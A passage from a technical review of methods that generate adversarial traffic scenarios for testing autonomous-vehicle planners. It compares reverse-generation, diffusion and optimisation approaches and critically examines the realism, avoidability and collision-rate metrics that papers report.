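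The length of the list also has a large effect. With only ten tokens, the collision rate was 20.3 per cent, because the most likely moves seldom include a dangerous one, so a failed attack at this setting usually looks like an uneventful drive. With 50 tokens, the rate was 79.4 per cent, barely higher than with 20, but the difference from recorded speeds tripled. Even a list of 20 guarantees only that each move is plausible by itself. A human driver might make any of these moves occasionally, but would rarely choose the most threatening one every half second.

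### Generating the approach backwards

Reverse generation fixes the collision first and then generates the adversarial vehicle's motion leading up to it. *Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) adds a new car to a recorded scene so that it touches the ego vehicle at a random moment. The new car gets a random heading, a speed somewhat above or below the ego vehicle's, and a position where the outlines of the two cars meet. A transformer trained to predict traffic both forward and backward in time then generates the new car's earlier motion in half-second steps.

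Each step chooses an acceleration $a$ and a turning rate $\omega$, then runs the vehicle model in reverse:

$$v_t = v_{t+1} - a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \omega\,\Delta t, \qquad x_t = x_{t+1} - \bar v \cos(\bar\theta)\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ is the heading, $x$ is one coordinate of the position, and $\bar v$ and $\bar\theta$ are averages over the step. If the car hits the ego vehicle at 8 metres per second while braking at 4 metres per second squared, then half a second earlier it was travelling at 10 metres per second and was 4.5 metres further back.

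Adv-BMT specifies the collision exactly, so its collision rate is 100 per cent by construction. As with any fixed attack, the collision happens only if the ego vehicle follows the path used to generate the attack. Liu and colleagues also built a version for training a driving agent, which generates new attacks from the agent's recent drives.

With reverse generation, all the uncertainty is in the approach to the collision. On a standard set of realism scores, where higher is better, the transformer scored 0.753 overall when predicting forwards and 0.554 backwards. Its score for staying on the road fell from 0.934 to 0.564. In a separate test on 500 scenes, the adversarial vehicle also hit other traffic in 39.1 per cent of cases.

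Adv-BMT discards cars that barely move and cars that turn too sharply, but its turning limit is loose. It allows a heading change of 0.8 per metre, which in radians means a turning radius as small as 1.25 metres, compared with 4.9 metres for the ordinary car in the earlier bicycle-model example.

*Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) attributes many unnatural paths into a collision to choosing the collision at random. If the chosen collision places a car sideways across a lane, for example, there may be no normal history for the model to reconstruct. The paper's method, COSTER, therefore uses ordinary traffic to decide when and where the collision happens.

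COSTER divides the road into small regions and predicts, for each one, whether a car is likely to be there and how it would be moving. It chooses the moment when the likely speeds around the ego vehicle are most varied, using the entropy

$$H_t = -\sum_i p_t(i)\,\log p_t(i)$$

where $p_t(i)$ is the probability of speed band $i$ at time $t$. If every likely speed falls in one band, $H_t$ is zero. If four bands are equally likely, it is about 1.39. COSTER then places a car in the nearby region most likely to contain one and slides it sideways or forwards, without turning it, until it touches the ego vehicle. Kim and Choi call the result a collision snapshot. A variational autoencoder generates the approach backwards from it, taking account of the surrounding cars at every step.

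To find out which part helps most, Kim and Choi swapped the components of the two methods:

| Collision state | Model that generates the approach | Adversarial vehicle off the road | Difference in acceleration distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adv-BMT's transformer | 62.3% | 0.302 |
| Random | COSTER's autoencoder | 51.8% | 0.115 |
| Snapshot | Adv-BMT's transformer | 19.4% | 0.286 |
| Snapshot | COSTER's autoencoder | 10.2% | 0.098 |

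A better collision state keeps the car on the road, whichever model generates the path to the collision. The autoencoder mainly makes the car's acceleration more normal. A tester could therefore keep Adv-BMT's transformer and fix much of the off-road driving by choosing the collision state more carefully.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Adv-BMT. Kim and Choi describe its collision time as fixed, but Liu and colleagues say they sample it from almost the whole recording, so the two papers may have used different settings.

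COSTER also has a collision rate of 100 per cent, but it produced a usable scenario from only 74.1 per cent of the recorded scenes. A reverse method's failures are the scenes that yield no usable scenario, and a collision rate calculated from the finished scenarios leaves them out. Choosing the moment by entropy made the crashes more varied. The spread of impact points around the ego vehicle was 86.2 degrees, compared with 70.2 degrees for a random moment. But Kim and Choi acknowledge that this method of choosing may overlook dangers in simpler traffic, such as a single car pulling out on a quiet road.

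*Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction* (2025) also starts by fixing the outcome, but lets the tester choose the type of collision and the time until it happens. The chosen crash may still be unavoidable for any planner, and neither Adv-BMT nor COSTER checks, as SaFeR does, that it can be avoided. When Cui and colleagues ran a reactive planner on Adv-BMT's scenarios from Waymo data, it solved only 32.4 per cent of them.

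## Measuring whether an attack is realistic

Papers on driving attacks use "realistic" for four different properties: a vehicle could drive the path, the motion resembles recorded driving, the interaction would occur on a real road, or a competent driver could have avoided the crash. A van that pulls out of a side street one metre in front of the ego vehicle has the first three properties, but a competent driver could not avoid the crash. A car reversing slowly along an empty motorway follows a path that a vehicle could drive and is easy to avoid, but drivers almost never do this. A good score on one property is weak evidence for the others, so each needs its own measure.

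### Whether a vehicle could drive the path

The simplest checks compare each moment of a path with physical limits. A tester calculates forward acceleration from the change in speed, and sideways acceleration by multiplying speed by turning rate, then counts the paths that require more acceleration than tyres can provide.

Separate limits on speed and turning can still allow turns that are too sharp for ordinary tyres. SaFeR's list of possible moves includes turning rates of up to 1.5 radians per second, whatever the speed. At 3 metres per second, this means a sideways acceleration of 4.5 metres per second squared, which ordinary tyres can manage, but at 10 metres per second it means 15, which is too much for them. Cui and colleagues restrict SaFeR to the 20 most likely moves, which probably rules out most such turns, but the physical limit doesn't rule them out. Zeng and colleagues lower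 the permitted turning rate as the speed rises, so their attacks can't use them.

The off-road rate is the share of vehicles whose outline leaves the drivable area. Papers often report it alongside the physical checks, although a real car can easily drive over a kerb. The rate also depends on the quality of the map and on where people park, so it is only useful when compared with the rate for the unmodified recordings. When Xie and colleagues replayed unmodified nuScenes recordings, 16.86 per cent of the background vehicles left the drivable area or hit something fixed. Three of the four attacks in the same comparison had lower rates, but this doesn't mean that their vehicles drove better than people.

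### Whether the motion resembles recorded driving

The most direct comparison measures how far the generated path is from the recorded one. The average displacement error is the mean distance between them over all time steps, and the final displacement error is the distance at the last step. DiffScene uses a similar measure, the Fréchet distance.

These distances suit forecasts, which can be compared with the one future that happened, but they are harder to interpret for attacks. A driver who turns left where the recorded driver turned right may finish 40 metres away and still be driving normally, while a car that drifts two metres into oncoming traffic stays much closer to the recording.

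Many papers therefore compare distributions. They sort the speeds or accelerations of all vehicles into bins and calculate how much the recorded and generated histograms differ. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both histograms with their average:

$$JSD = \tfrac12 \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12 \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \tfrac12(p_i + q_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the recorded share in bin $i$ and $q_i$ the generated share. It is zero for identical histograms and reaches its maximum of 0.693 when they have no bin in common.

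The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which someone would have to change the recorded speeds to turn them into the generated ones. For bins of equal spacing $\Delta$, it is

$$W = \Delta \sum_i |P_i - Q_i|$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the running totals of the two sets of shares. Suppose the traffic has only three speeds, 5 metres per second apart:

| Speed | Recorded share | Generated share | Average | Recorded running total | Generated running total |
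|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 m/s | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 15 m/s | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The sum is 0.0121 for the recorded shares and 0.0104 for the generated shares. Their average is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, about 0.011 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The running totals differ by 0.1 in two of the bins, so the Wasserstein distance is 5 × (0.1 + 0.1) = 1.0 metre per second. Moving a tenth of the cars from 5 to 15 metres per second gives the same answer.

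Unlike the divergence, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the bins are. If the shares for 10 and 15 metres per second trade places in both histograms, the extra tenth of the cars has to move only from 5 to 10 metres per second. The Wasserstein distance halves to 0.5 metres per second, but the divergence stays at 0.011. The Wasserstein distance also has a physical unit, which makes it easier to judge whether a difference matters.

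Readers need to know how each paper calculated its divergence before comparing the results. Using logarithms to base 2 changes the example's divergence from 0.011 to 0.016, and some software returns the square root of the divergence, which is 0.106 for the original calculation. Xie and colleagues report speed divergences of about 0.01 for most of the traffic models they tested without an attack, while Cui and colleagues report 0.16 to 0.29 for attacking vehicles. Much of that difference could come from the choice of vehicles, bins or formula.

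Small samples also create differences. Two random samples from the same traffic, each with $n$ independent readings sorted into $k$ bins, have an average divergence of roughly $(k-1)/(4n)$. With three bins and 50 readings per sample, that is 0.01, nearly the whole difference in the example. Consecutive readings from one car aren't independent, so the number of cars matters more than the number of readings.

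Zeng and colleagues set a baseline by splitting the recordings into random halves and comparing them. The Wasserstein distance between the accelerations in the two halves averaged 0.15 metres per second squared on nuScenes and 0.10 on CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and converted traffic scenes, so a distance of that size is no evidence of unnatural driving. The distances for their attacking vehicles were clearly larger, at 0.89 on nuScenes and 1.08 on CommonRoad. But on nuScenes the traffic model's vehicles already had a distance of 0.47 before the attack, so the attack doesn't account for the whole gap.

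Zeng and colleagues' jerk figures show that a lower distance can be misleading. On nuScenes, the unaltered vehicles had a jerk distance of 1.51 and the attackers 0.83. They explain that the optimisation smooths the traffic model's jittery output, so the improvement doesn't mean that the attackers drive more like people.

An attack can also score well because the attacker is pooled with the other cars. Suppose 19 cars match the recordings exactly and one attacker drives only at speeds that never occur in them. The attacker alone has the maximum divergence of 0.693, but with all 20 cars in one histogram, the divergence is about 0.018. A tester who wants to know whether the attacker drives like a person has to measure the attacker separately.

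### Identical histograms, different driving

Histograms of a car's motion don't show whether that motion suits its surroundings. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 3 metres per second squared and stops five seconds later. In one scene it stops behind a queue at a red light, as drivers do every day. In another it stops in the middle lane of an otherwise empty motorway with the ego vehicle right behind it, which drivers almost never do. The car's speed, acceleration, jerk and turning rate are the same at every moment in both scenes, so the histograms are identical, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance between them are zero.

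A speed histogram also doesn't record the order of the speeds. Suppose a car's speeds at half-second intervals are 5, 10, 15, 10 and 5 metres per second. Rearranging them as 5, 15, 5, 10 and 10 leaves the histogram unchanged, but the car now gains 10 metres per second in half a second, an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. An acceleration histogram would reveal this, but it wouldn't distinguish the red light from the motorway.

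Adding a measure that involves other vehicles helps a little. Xie and colleagues include a histogram of times to collision when they test their traffic model without an attack. This measure is harder to use for an attack, because the purpose of an attack is to make the time to collision unusually short.

Some measures hardly change with the attack. *RCG* reports Wasserstein distances for heading angle and acceleration. The heading distance was 0.134 for unmodified scenes and between 0.135 and 0.138 for all five attacks tested. The acceleration distance ranged from 0.117 to 0.617 across the same attacks, so it at least separated them. A paper that reported only the heading distance could have called any of the attacks realistic.

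Counting collisions among background vehicles is a crude way to test whether the interaction is realistic. Xie and colleagues call this measure "common sense" and define it as the percentage of background vehicles that collide, excluding collisions with the ego vehicle. If two background vehicles crash into each other just as the attacker cuts in, the tester has reason to suspect the simulation. But real accidents sometimes involve several vehicles, and a low rate only shows that the background vehicles avoided each other.

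### Which recordings to compare with

Nearly all these measures compare scenarios with ordinary traffic, so they share the GAN discriminator's bias against rare but real behaviour. An accurate reconstruction of a real accident would score badly because of its hard braking, late swerves and tiny gaps between vehicles.

The RCG researchers looked for a better reference in about 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents. They discarded videos with poor tracking, unavoidable collisions or too little footage before the impact. This left 144 crashes and the trajectories of 385 road users. The trajectories are approximate because computer-vision software estimated them from single-camera footage.

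The researchers then labelled what each person did and whether it made the situation safer or more dangerous. Of 117 manoeuvres they considered unsafe, 83 consisted of doing nothing. In another 228 cases, someone braked or swerved and made the crash less severe or less likely. The researchers had chosen crashes with subtle or reactive behaviour, so these counts may exaggerate how often people react. Even so, this behaviour is quite different from that of a driver who steers towards a victim until contact, which a distance-based attack rewards.

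Crash data play a smaller part in RCG than its full name, Real-world Crash Grounding, suggests. The method first learns from ordinary Waymo recordings. A formula compares how dangerous a driver's behaviour was with how dangerous it would have been to stay in the lane at a constant speed. The researchers set the cut-offs so that about a third of behaviours count as safe, a third as neutral and a third as unsafe, so an "unsafe" example is one from the worst third of ordinary driving. The crash trajectories adjust how the network measures similarity. RCG then takes the six candidate paths that come closest to the ego vehicle and picks the one most similar to the unsafe examples.

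RCG's realism scores are still Wasserstein distances that compare the attacker with the normal path the same vehicle drove in the recording, and they don't use the crash data. The researchers call these distances a rough proxy. An attack that perfectly reproduced one of the 144 crashes could score worse than one that barely departed from normal driving.

Their one change was to drop the penalty that earlier work had given attackers for leaving the road, because vehicles often leave the road in real crashes. This makes sense for a driver who swerves onto the verge to avoid an impact, but less sense for an attacker who cuts across a pavement to cause one. The off-road rate counts both. A tester could separate them by recording when the vehicle left the road and whether it was moving towards the ego vehicle or away from it.

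### Synthetic crashes and California's records

Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must report every collision to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. *Synthetic vs. Real*, by Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi, uses these reports to check DeepScenario, a collection of simulated crashes. The paper compares 282 reports in which the vehicle had been driving itself with 1,049 simulated collisions of the Apollo driving system on a San Francisco map. DeepScenario's scenarios come from random choice, greedy search and reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't test GANs or diffusion models.

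They compared five attributes: weather, lighting, road surface, road condition and collision type. The shares differed a great deal:

| Collision type | California reports | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| Rear end | 63.48% | 41.37% |
| Sideswipe | 17.38% | 34.60% |
| Broadside | 8.51% | 10.39% |
| Head-on | 3.55% | 0.86% |
| Hit an object | 2.84% | 2.67% |
| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.36% | 10.11% |
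| Other | 3.90% | 0% |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two columns is about 0.073 nats, over six times the value in the speed example. Pedestrian collisions account for almost two fifths of the divergence. The weather differed even more, with rain in 4.97 per cent of the real collisions and 49.19 per cent of the simulated ones, because DeepScenario used sunny and rainy weather about equally often.

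But when Song and colleagues compared individual scenarios, they concluded that the two sets were similar. The simulated crashes had only 24 distinct combinations of attributes, and 17 of these exactly matched a real crash. The two findings are compatible because a type of crash can occur in both sets and still be far too common in one of them.

However, the 17 matches are weak evidence of realism. DeepScenario has two weather settings, two lighting settings and six collision types, and all 24 possible combinations occurred. The number of matches therefore depends mostly on which combinations have happened in California. The five attributes also leave out speeds, positions and manoeuvres, so a gentle bump in a queue and a full-speed motorway crash can both count as a rear-end collision on a clear, dry day.

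The real crash records have gaps too. Song and colleagues did not know where, when or in what weather the companies tested. It rained in San Francisco on 18.63 per cent of days in 2023, so the small share of crashes in rain could mean companies tested less on wet days. DeepScenario's first author confirmed in an interview that the simulator also had limitations, including vehicles that could fly into the air after a collision.

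Rear-end collisions made up nearly two thirds of the real crashes in the California reports, but Strive excludes attacks from behind. The reported collision type doesn't record which vehicle ran into the other. If other drivers ran into the autonomous vehicle in most of these cases, a test that reproduced the California figures would consist largely of crashes that were uninformative about the planner.

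### Whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash

Strive's search for an escape path assumes the driver knows in advance exactly what will happen. If the search finds no path, one may still exist.

Foresight is a common problem with this kind of test. Zeng and colleagues also optimise the ego vehicle's response with the attacker's whole path already known. In 87 per cent of 400 attempts where the response could start at any time, the ego vehicle changed course before the attack was visible.

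They prevent this by keeping the ego vehicle on its original path until the attack becomes observable, and then for another 0.6 seconds to allow for reaction time. A car ahead counts as observably braking once it has decelerated at more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. They also replace the optimised response with a simple one, in which the ego vehicle waits for the same delay and then brakes in its lane. This avoided a collision in all 284 scenarios that their other checks had accepted, so the scenarios were fair even to a driver who could not foresee the attack.

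The scenarios may also have been too easy. The plain response never required braking harder than 2 metres per second squared. In the nuScenes scenes where the car ahead braked, the median for valid scenarios was at most 0.5, which a passenger would barely notice. When Zeng and colleagues asked for more severe attacks, the median rose to 2.0, but the number of valid scenarios fell from 73 to 64 out of 100. Papers that report solvability should also report the required braking, because harmless scenarios are always solvable.

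The assumed reaction time can decide the verdict. If the ego vehicle approaches a slower car with a gap $g$ and a closing speed $\Delta v$, and waits for a time $t_r$ before braking, it has to slow down at

$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(g - \Delta v\, t_r)}$$

In the earlier cut-in example, with a 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second, a delay of 0.6 seconds raises the required braking from 1.25 to 1.8 metres per second squared. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it can avoid the crash with any delay up to about 1.7 seconds. Two testers could agree on everything that happened in the scenario and still disagree about whether it was fair.

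Reachable sets can show whether a crash was avoidable without relying on one planner or one search. The calculation starts from the ego vehicle's position and speed and finds every state the vehicle could reach a moment later with any permitted steering, braking and acceleration. It removes the states that overlap another vehicle or leave the road, then repeats from those that remain. If no states are left before the scenario ends, the crash was unavoidable. Zeng and colleagues describe earlier work on CommonRoad that changes the surrounding traffic to shrink this set of safe states, which makes a scene harder for every planner.

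A competent driver may still be unable to carry out an escape found this way, for instance if it requires full braking at exactly the right instant. SaFeR replaces the full calculation with a trained network. Cui and colleagues checked the network by mapping the region from which it predicted an unavoidable crash. The region grew as the adversarial vehicle's speed rose from 2 to 6 metres per second, and it stretched along the direction of travel. Both results make physical sense, but they don't show that the region's boundary is in the right place.

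Cui and colleagues also run a reactive planner through the scenarios. If the planner avoids a crash, the scenario can be solved, but a crash may mean either that the scenario was impossible or that the planner was poor. A tester should calculate the solution rate only from attacks that also hit a replayed ego vehicle, because any planner can avoid a crash when the attack misses.

*ScenePilot* (2026) combines a physics-based feasibility score with a learned prediction of risk to find scenarios that are only just avoidable. However, it uses a surrogate planner to help select them, and the paper warns that the selection may favour that planner's particular weaknesses.

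A planner isn't necessarily to blame for a collision it could have avoided. An ego vehicle waiting at a red light might escape a rear-end collision by driving through the junction, but it would be wrong to fault the planner for staying put. Zeng and colleagues excuse the ego vehicle when another vehicle hits it from behind, an exception that applied to 14 of their 284 valid scenarios.

A more general approach is to compare the planner with a reference driver, a model of how a careful person would have driven in its place. If the reference driver would have avoided the crash, the planner is at fault. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes fault this way, according to Zeng and colleagues. The result depends on how good the reference driver is. In the cut-in example, a planner that crashed would be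 at fault if the reference driver had a delay of 0.6 seconds, but not if it had a delay of 1.8 seconds, because the slower reference driver would crash too.

### How likely the scenario is on a real road

A drivable, ordinary-looking and avoidable attack might still almost never happen in real driving. Xie and colleagues suggest estimating how likely a simulated scenario is in real traffic, which would address this, but none of the measures they report estimates that likelihood.

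Knowing how often each scenario occurs would change what developers fix first. Suppose a planner fails in two scenarios, one that occurs every million kilometres and another that occurs every ten billion. Fixing the first prevents 10,000 times as many crashes, but each scenario counts as one failure in a collision rate.

The probabilities that a traffic model such as SaFeR's assigns to single moves aren't enough to show whether a whole attack is realistic. If an attacker makes twelve choices in six seconds, and human drivers would make each one a fifth as often as their usual choice, the whole path would be about 240 million times less likely than the usual one, assuming the choices were independent. Real choices aren't independent, since a driver who has started to cut across will probably continue, so the true figure could be far smaller. A model trained on data with almost no crashes can't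 reliably estimate how much smaller.

Crash statistics can serve as a rough measure of realism. Zeng and colleagues used the US road-safety agency's list of 37 pre-crash situations, 23 of which involve another road user and suit this kind of simulation. Their method produced at least one valid scenario for 11 types, which together account for 46.9 per cent of all crashes. This shows that the attacks belong to common categories, although a common category can also contain very unusual crashes. A single success was also enough to count a type, and only one attempt in 16 worked for the type in which the car ahead slows down.

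### What a credible report must state

Zeng and colleagues use separate software to judge their scenarios, because a method can exploit mistakes in its own acceptance test. The independent checks rejected only one of the 204 scenarios that their method accepted in the main comparison. Zeng and colleagues also group attacks by recording location or scene when they calculate uncertainty, since attacks on the same scene aren't independent. With 100 attempts, their rates are uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

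Anyone who calls an attack realistic should state:

- the limits on acceleration and turning, including how they change with speed;
- the recordings used as a reference, the bins and formula, and the score when one half of the recordings is compared with the other;
- the realism of the attacking vehicle on its own, separate from the background traffic;
- off-road and background-collision rates, with the same figures for unmodified recordings;
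- the share of crashes that a driver could have avoided, the reaction time and braking limit assumed, and how hard the driver had to brake;
- the rule for deciding fault, and who or what applied it;
- the number of independent scenes, the uncertainty, and how many scenes produced no usable attack;
- an estimate of how often the scenario would occur on real roads, or a plain statement that there is none.

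## How generative and optimisation-based attacks compare in tests

Papers that introduce a generative attack usually report that it is more realistic than the optimised attacks they tested. The reported advantage ranges from almost nothing to more than a factor of two. Strive, the most common baseline, nearly tied with the diffusion attack in one test, produced very unnatural scenarios in another, and was slightly ahead in a third.

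### AdvDiffuser's narrow lead

Xie and colleagues tested AdvDiffuser on nuScenes against a simple rule-based planner. They compared AdvDiffuser with log replay, AdvSim, Strive and Adv-RL, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

| Traffic | Collision rate | Speed at impact | Divergence × 100 | Background collisions | Faster than 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 8.45% | 7.73 m/s | 0.14 | 0.0% | – |
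| AdvSim | 18.54% | 4.72 m/s | 3.48 | 0.94% | No |
| Strive | 10.33% | 5.88 m/s | 2.64 | 0.43% | No |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 5.46 m/s | 7.48 | 5.21% | Yes |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 7.26 m/s | 2.49 | 0.27% | Yes |

The divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from recorded traffic. Xie and colleagues don't specify whether this column covers speed, acceleration or time to collision.

AdvDiffuser narrowly beats Strive in every column. The collision rates are consistent with a test of 426 scenes, which would mean 47 crashes for AdvDiffuser and 44 for Strive. Xie and colleagues give no error bars, but with that many scenes a rate near 11 per cent is uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way, so a difference of three crashes could easily be chance. AdvDiffuser's lead in divergence is 0.15, about the same as the score of 0.14 for replayed traffic, which repeats the recordings.

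AdvSim caused 79 crashes, well beyond what chance would explain, but its traffic was less natural, with more than three times AdvDiffuser's rate of background collisions. This trade-off between danger and realism leaves open which method is better. To find out, Xie and colleagues would have to strengthen AdvDiffuser's guidance until it caused as many crashes as AdvSim, then measure its realism again.

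It is hard to tell how much danger AdvDiffuser adds. It led to only 11 more crashes than the 36 from log replay alone. That difference may understate its effect, because replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle and AdvDiffuser's can. The comparison doesn't include the right baseline, which would be AdvDiffuser's own traffic without guidance. Replay also produced the fastest impacts, which makes it hard to treat AdvDiffuser's higher impact speeds as an advantage over the other attacks, as Xie and colleagues do.

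Xie and colleagues also gave the search-based attacks, AdvSim and Strive, only 20 rounds of optimisation each, whereas Strive normally takes 200 iterations and AdvSim 75 planner runs. A longer search would probably have caused more crashes, but it could also have made the traffic less like normal driving. The short limit may therefore have made Strive look weaker and more realistic than it usually is.

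AdvDiffuser's clearest advantage over both search methods is speed. Only AdvDiffuser and Adv-RL could run in real time, because neither has to run the planner repeatedly before each attack. However, Adv-RL produced the least natural traffic of all the methods.

### DiffScene's wide lead

Xu and colleagues report a much larger gap. They tested each attack in CARLA on three driving programs trained by reinforcement learning, with 100 scenarios for each of three traffic situations. DiffScene caused collisions in 85 per cent of junction crossings, 87 per cent of red-light scenarios and 79 per cent of right turns, compared with 72, 73 and 53 per cent for Strive.

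CARLA's own scenario generator, which combines rules with a grid search, outperformed Strive on right turns, reaching 68 per cent. Strive's results for right turns also varied widely across the three driving programs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. Xu and colleagues generated the scenarios against a separate surrogate planner, so DiffScene's higher rates partly reflect how well its scenarios work against programs they weren't designed to attack.

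DiffScene's accelerations were also closer to the reference. Their Wasserstein distance from it was 0.37 to 0.48, depending on the situation, compared with 0.88 to 1.07 for Strive. AdvSim, which has no learned traffic model, came much closer to DiffScene than Strive did, at 0.47 to 0.59.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence ranks the attacks differently. AdvSim scored above 10 in all three situations, far worse than Strive, whose scores ran from 1.38 to 2.17. This divergence becomes very large when one driver often uses accelerations that the other almost never uses, even if the two drivers' accelerations are close in value. In right turns, DiffScene scored 1.41, slightly worse than Strive (1.38) and clearly worse than AT (0.99), an optimisation-based attack that searches over trajectories under hand-written constraints.

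AT also did well on path shape. Its Fréchet distances from the reference paths were 1.12, 1.11 and 2.14, compared with 1.04, 1.04 and 1.99 for DiffScene. On the two other path measures, AT's distances were 1.4 to 1.8 times DiffScene's. A search without a learned traffic model can therefore come fairly close to a diffusion model, at least by these measures.

The choice of reference favours DiffScene, because its training data and the reference paths both come from driving programs trained in CARLA, not from human drivers. Xu and colleagues also report how often the attacker keeps to a typical speed. At junction crossings, DiffScene scored 0.43 and Strive scored 0.31, but DiffScene's lead is unsurprising because its objective rewards keeping to a typical speed.

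### Why the verdicts on Strive differ

Strive's worst results in DiffScene's tests are for path shape. Xu and colleagues omit scores above 100 from their table, so only one of Strive's nine path scores appears. That score, an average distance between Strive's paths and the reference paths at junction crossings, is 94.78, compared with 0.19 for DiffScene.

If the unit is metres, odd driving alone can hardly explain such a gap. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers only 90 metres in the six seconds that Strive normally generates. Strive's car also hit the ego vehicle in 72 per cent of these scenarios, so it can't usually have been that far away. A few wildly wrong paths may dominate the average, or the car may have run far off course after the impact. Either way, the average is a poor guide to how the successful attacks looked.

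Xu and colleagues attribute the deviation to Strive's weak limits on how far a path may stray from normal driving. Strive does loosen its penalty for the car about to cause the crash. But the version of Strive in AdvDiffuser's tests also searched over latent codes, and its traffic was nearly as close to the recordings as AdvDiffuser's, so something else must account for much of the difference.

One possible explanation is how Xu and colleagues adapted Strive to SafeBench, a CARLA test suite. They used Strive's official parameters. If these included the network weights, the traffic model had learned from recordings of Boston and Singapore but was running on simulated streets. The unfamiliar maps and starting positions could have made its decoder produce nonsense. In AdvDiffuser's tests, by contrast, all the traffic models used the same type of context encoder and worked with nuScenes.

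The studies also used different reference data. Xie and colleagues compared Strive with human driving, which its traffic model had learned to reproduce, while Xu and colleagues compared it with a simulated driver. Driving style could explain the differences in acceleration, but the 95-metre gap is too large for that.

The two tests also measured different vehicles. Xie and colleagues measured the background traffic as a whole, so one strange attacker has little effect on their result. Xu and colleagues measured only the attacker, the car for which Strive relaxes its realism standards. Their criticism could therefore be partly right even if their path scores are unreliable. AdvDiffuser's test is the better guide to how Strive compares on human traffic, though it may hide the attacker's worst driving.

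### Safe-Sim against Strive

Chang and colleagues tested Safe-Sim and Strive on nuScenes against the rule-based planner from Strive's software. Safe-Sim hit the ego vehicle in 43.2 per cent of scenes and Strive in 36.4 per cent. These figures fit 19 and 16 crashes in 44 scenes, a difference of three. With so few scenes, each rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way.

The difference in realism was much larger. Safe-Sim's score, a Wasserstein distance that combines accelerations and jerk, was 0.38, while Strive's was 0.85. The score covers every vehicle except the ego vehicle, so it mostly describes cars that aren't attacking. The attackers left the road in 11.4 per cent of scenes with both methods.

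That tie contradicts Chang and colleagues' claim that Safe-Sim did better than Strive on every measure. The claim also depends on treating a lower relative speed at impact as better. Li and colleagues, who later tested the same two attacks, treat a higher speed as better because the collision is more severe. A reader who only counts wins in the two papers could therefore count the same result for an attack in one paper and against it in the other.

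Chang and colleagues also wrote their own version of DiffScene for this test. It caused collisions in 18.2 per cent of scenes, half as often as Strive, although the DiffScene paper had reported more collisions for DiffScene than for Strive. Its realism score of 0.52 was better than Strive's, but the other cars left the road in 11.4 per cent of cases, compared with 2.2 per cent for Strive. The two papers used different simulators, planners and code, so the result can't show which is right about DiffScene, but it does suggest that a method's collision rate in one paper is a poor predictor of its rate in another.

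### Sampling and searching with the same traffic model

LD-Scene allows the cleanest comparison of sampling with optimisation, because it reuses the encoders and decoder trained for Strive. Strive finds the decoder's latent codes by optimisation, while LD-Scene generates them with a diffusion model. Peng and colleagues compared the two on nuScenes with a rule-based planner.

LD-Scene's attacker hit the ego vehicle in 40.75 per cent of scenarios, compared with 22.69 per cent for Strive's. It also left the road less often, in 12.52 per cent of cases compared with 18.94 per cent. When Peng and colleagues removed LD-Scene's realism cost terms and kept only the adversarial one, the off-road rate rose to just 13.15 per cent, so the lower rate doesn't depend on the realism terms.

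However, LD-Scene caused more collisions involving the rest of the traffic than Strive did. Its attacker hit bystanders in 4.93 per cent of cases, compared with 0.90 per cent for Strive's, and bystanders hit one another in 0.66 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent. Without any guidance, LD-Scene's rates were even higher, at 6.12 and 2.86 per cent, so the attack itself isn't the main cause.

A likely reason is that Strive starts with codes that reproduce a recorded scene, in which real drivers avoided each other, and then changes them. LD-Scene generates every car's codes from random noise, so its model has to coordinate the traffic itself. Search therefore has an advantage in handling the bystanders, although LD-Scene's attacker stayed on the road more often.

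Sampling may not explain the whole result, because the methods also differed in other ways. LD-Scene generated ten candidate futures for each car and kept the one that best met its objective. Peng and colleagues also used a standard rule to choose the attacker, usually the car closest to the ego vehicle. Strive normally lets the attacker change during the search, so if they prevented this, Strive may have produced fewer crashes than it otherwise would have.

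They also treat higher attacker acceleration as a sign of a more effective attack (1.36 for LD-Scene, 0.88 for Strive). In other tests, it would make an attack look less realistic.

LD-Scene took 229 seconds on average, while AdvSim took 338 and Strive 610. In Chang and colleagues' test, Safe-Sim took 105 seconds and Strive 427. LD-Scene and Safe-Sim, which use diffusion, were therefore faster than the optimisation-based attacks, but far slower than AdvDiffuser, which runs in real time.

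### Newer generative attacks

In tests by Liu and colleagues on 500 recorded Waymo scenarios, Strive's attackers moved more realistically than Adv-BMT's. They compared the attackers' speeds and accelerations with the recordings, where a lower divergence means a closer match. Speed divergence was 0.117 for Strive, 0.137 for CAT, another older attack, and 0.142 for Adv-BMT. Strive and Adv-BMT were almost equal on acceleration, at 0.432 and 0.435.

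Adv-BMT caused a collision every time, as it is designed to, while Strive did so in 53.4 per cent of cases. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the small loss of realism and present it as a trade-off for variety. Each method made six attempts per scene, and they found that the older attacks produced nearly the same trajectory every time. This lack of variety could matter more to a tester looking for different failures than a difference of 0.025 in speed divergence.

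Their version of Strive may not have been the full one. It took 9.53 seconds per scenario, but Strive took several minutes in its original paper and in the tests of Safe-Sim and LD-Scene. Generating attacks against a recorded path, without running a planner in the loop, would save much of that time. A shorter search could also have kept the attacker closer to normal driving.

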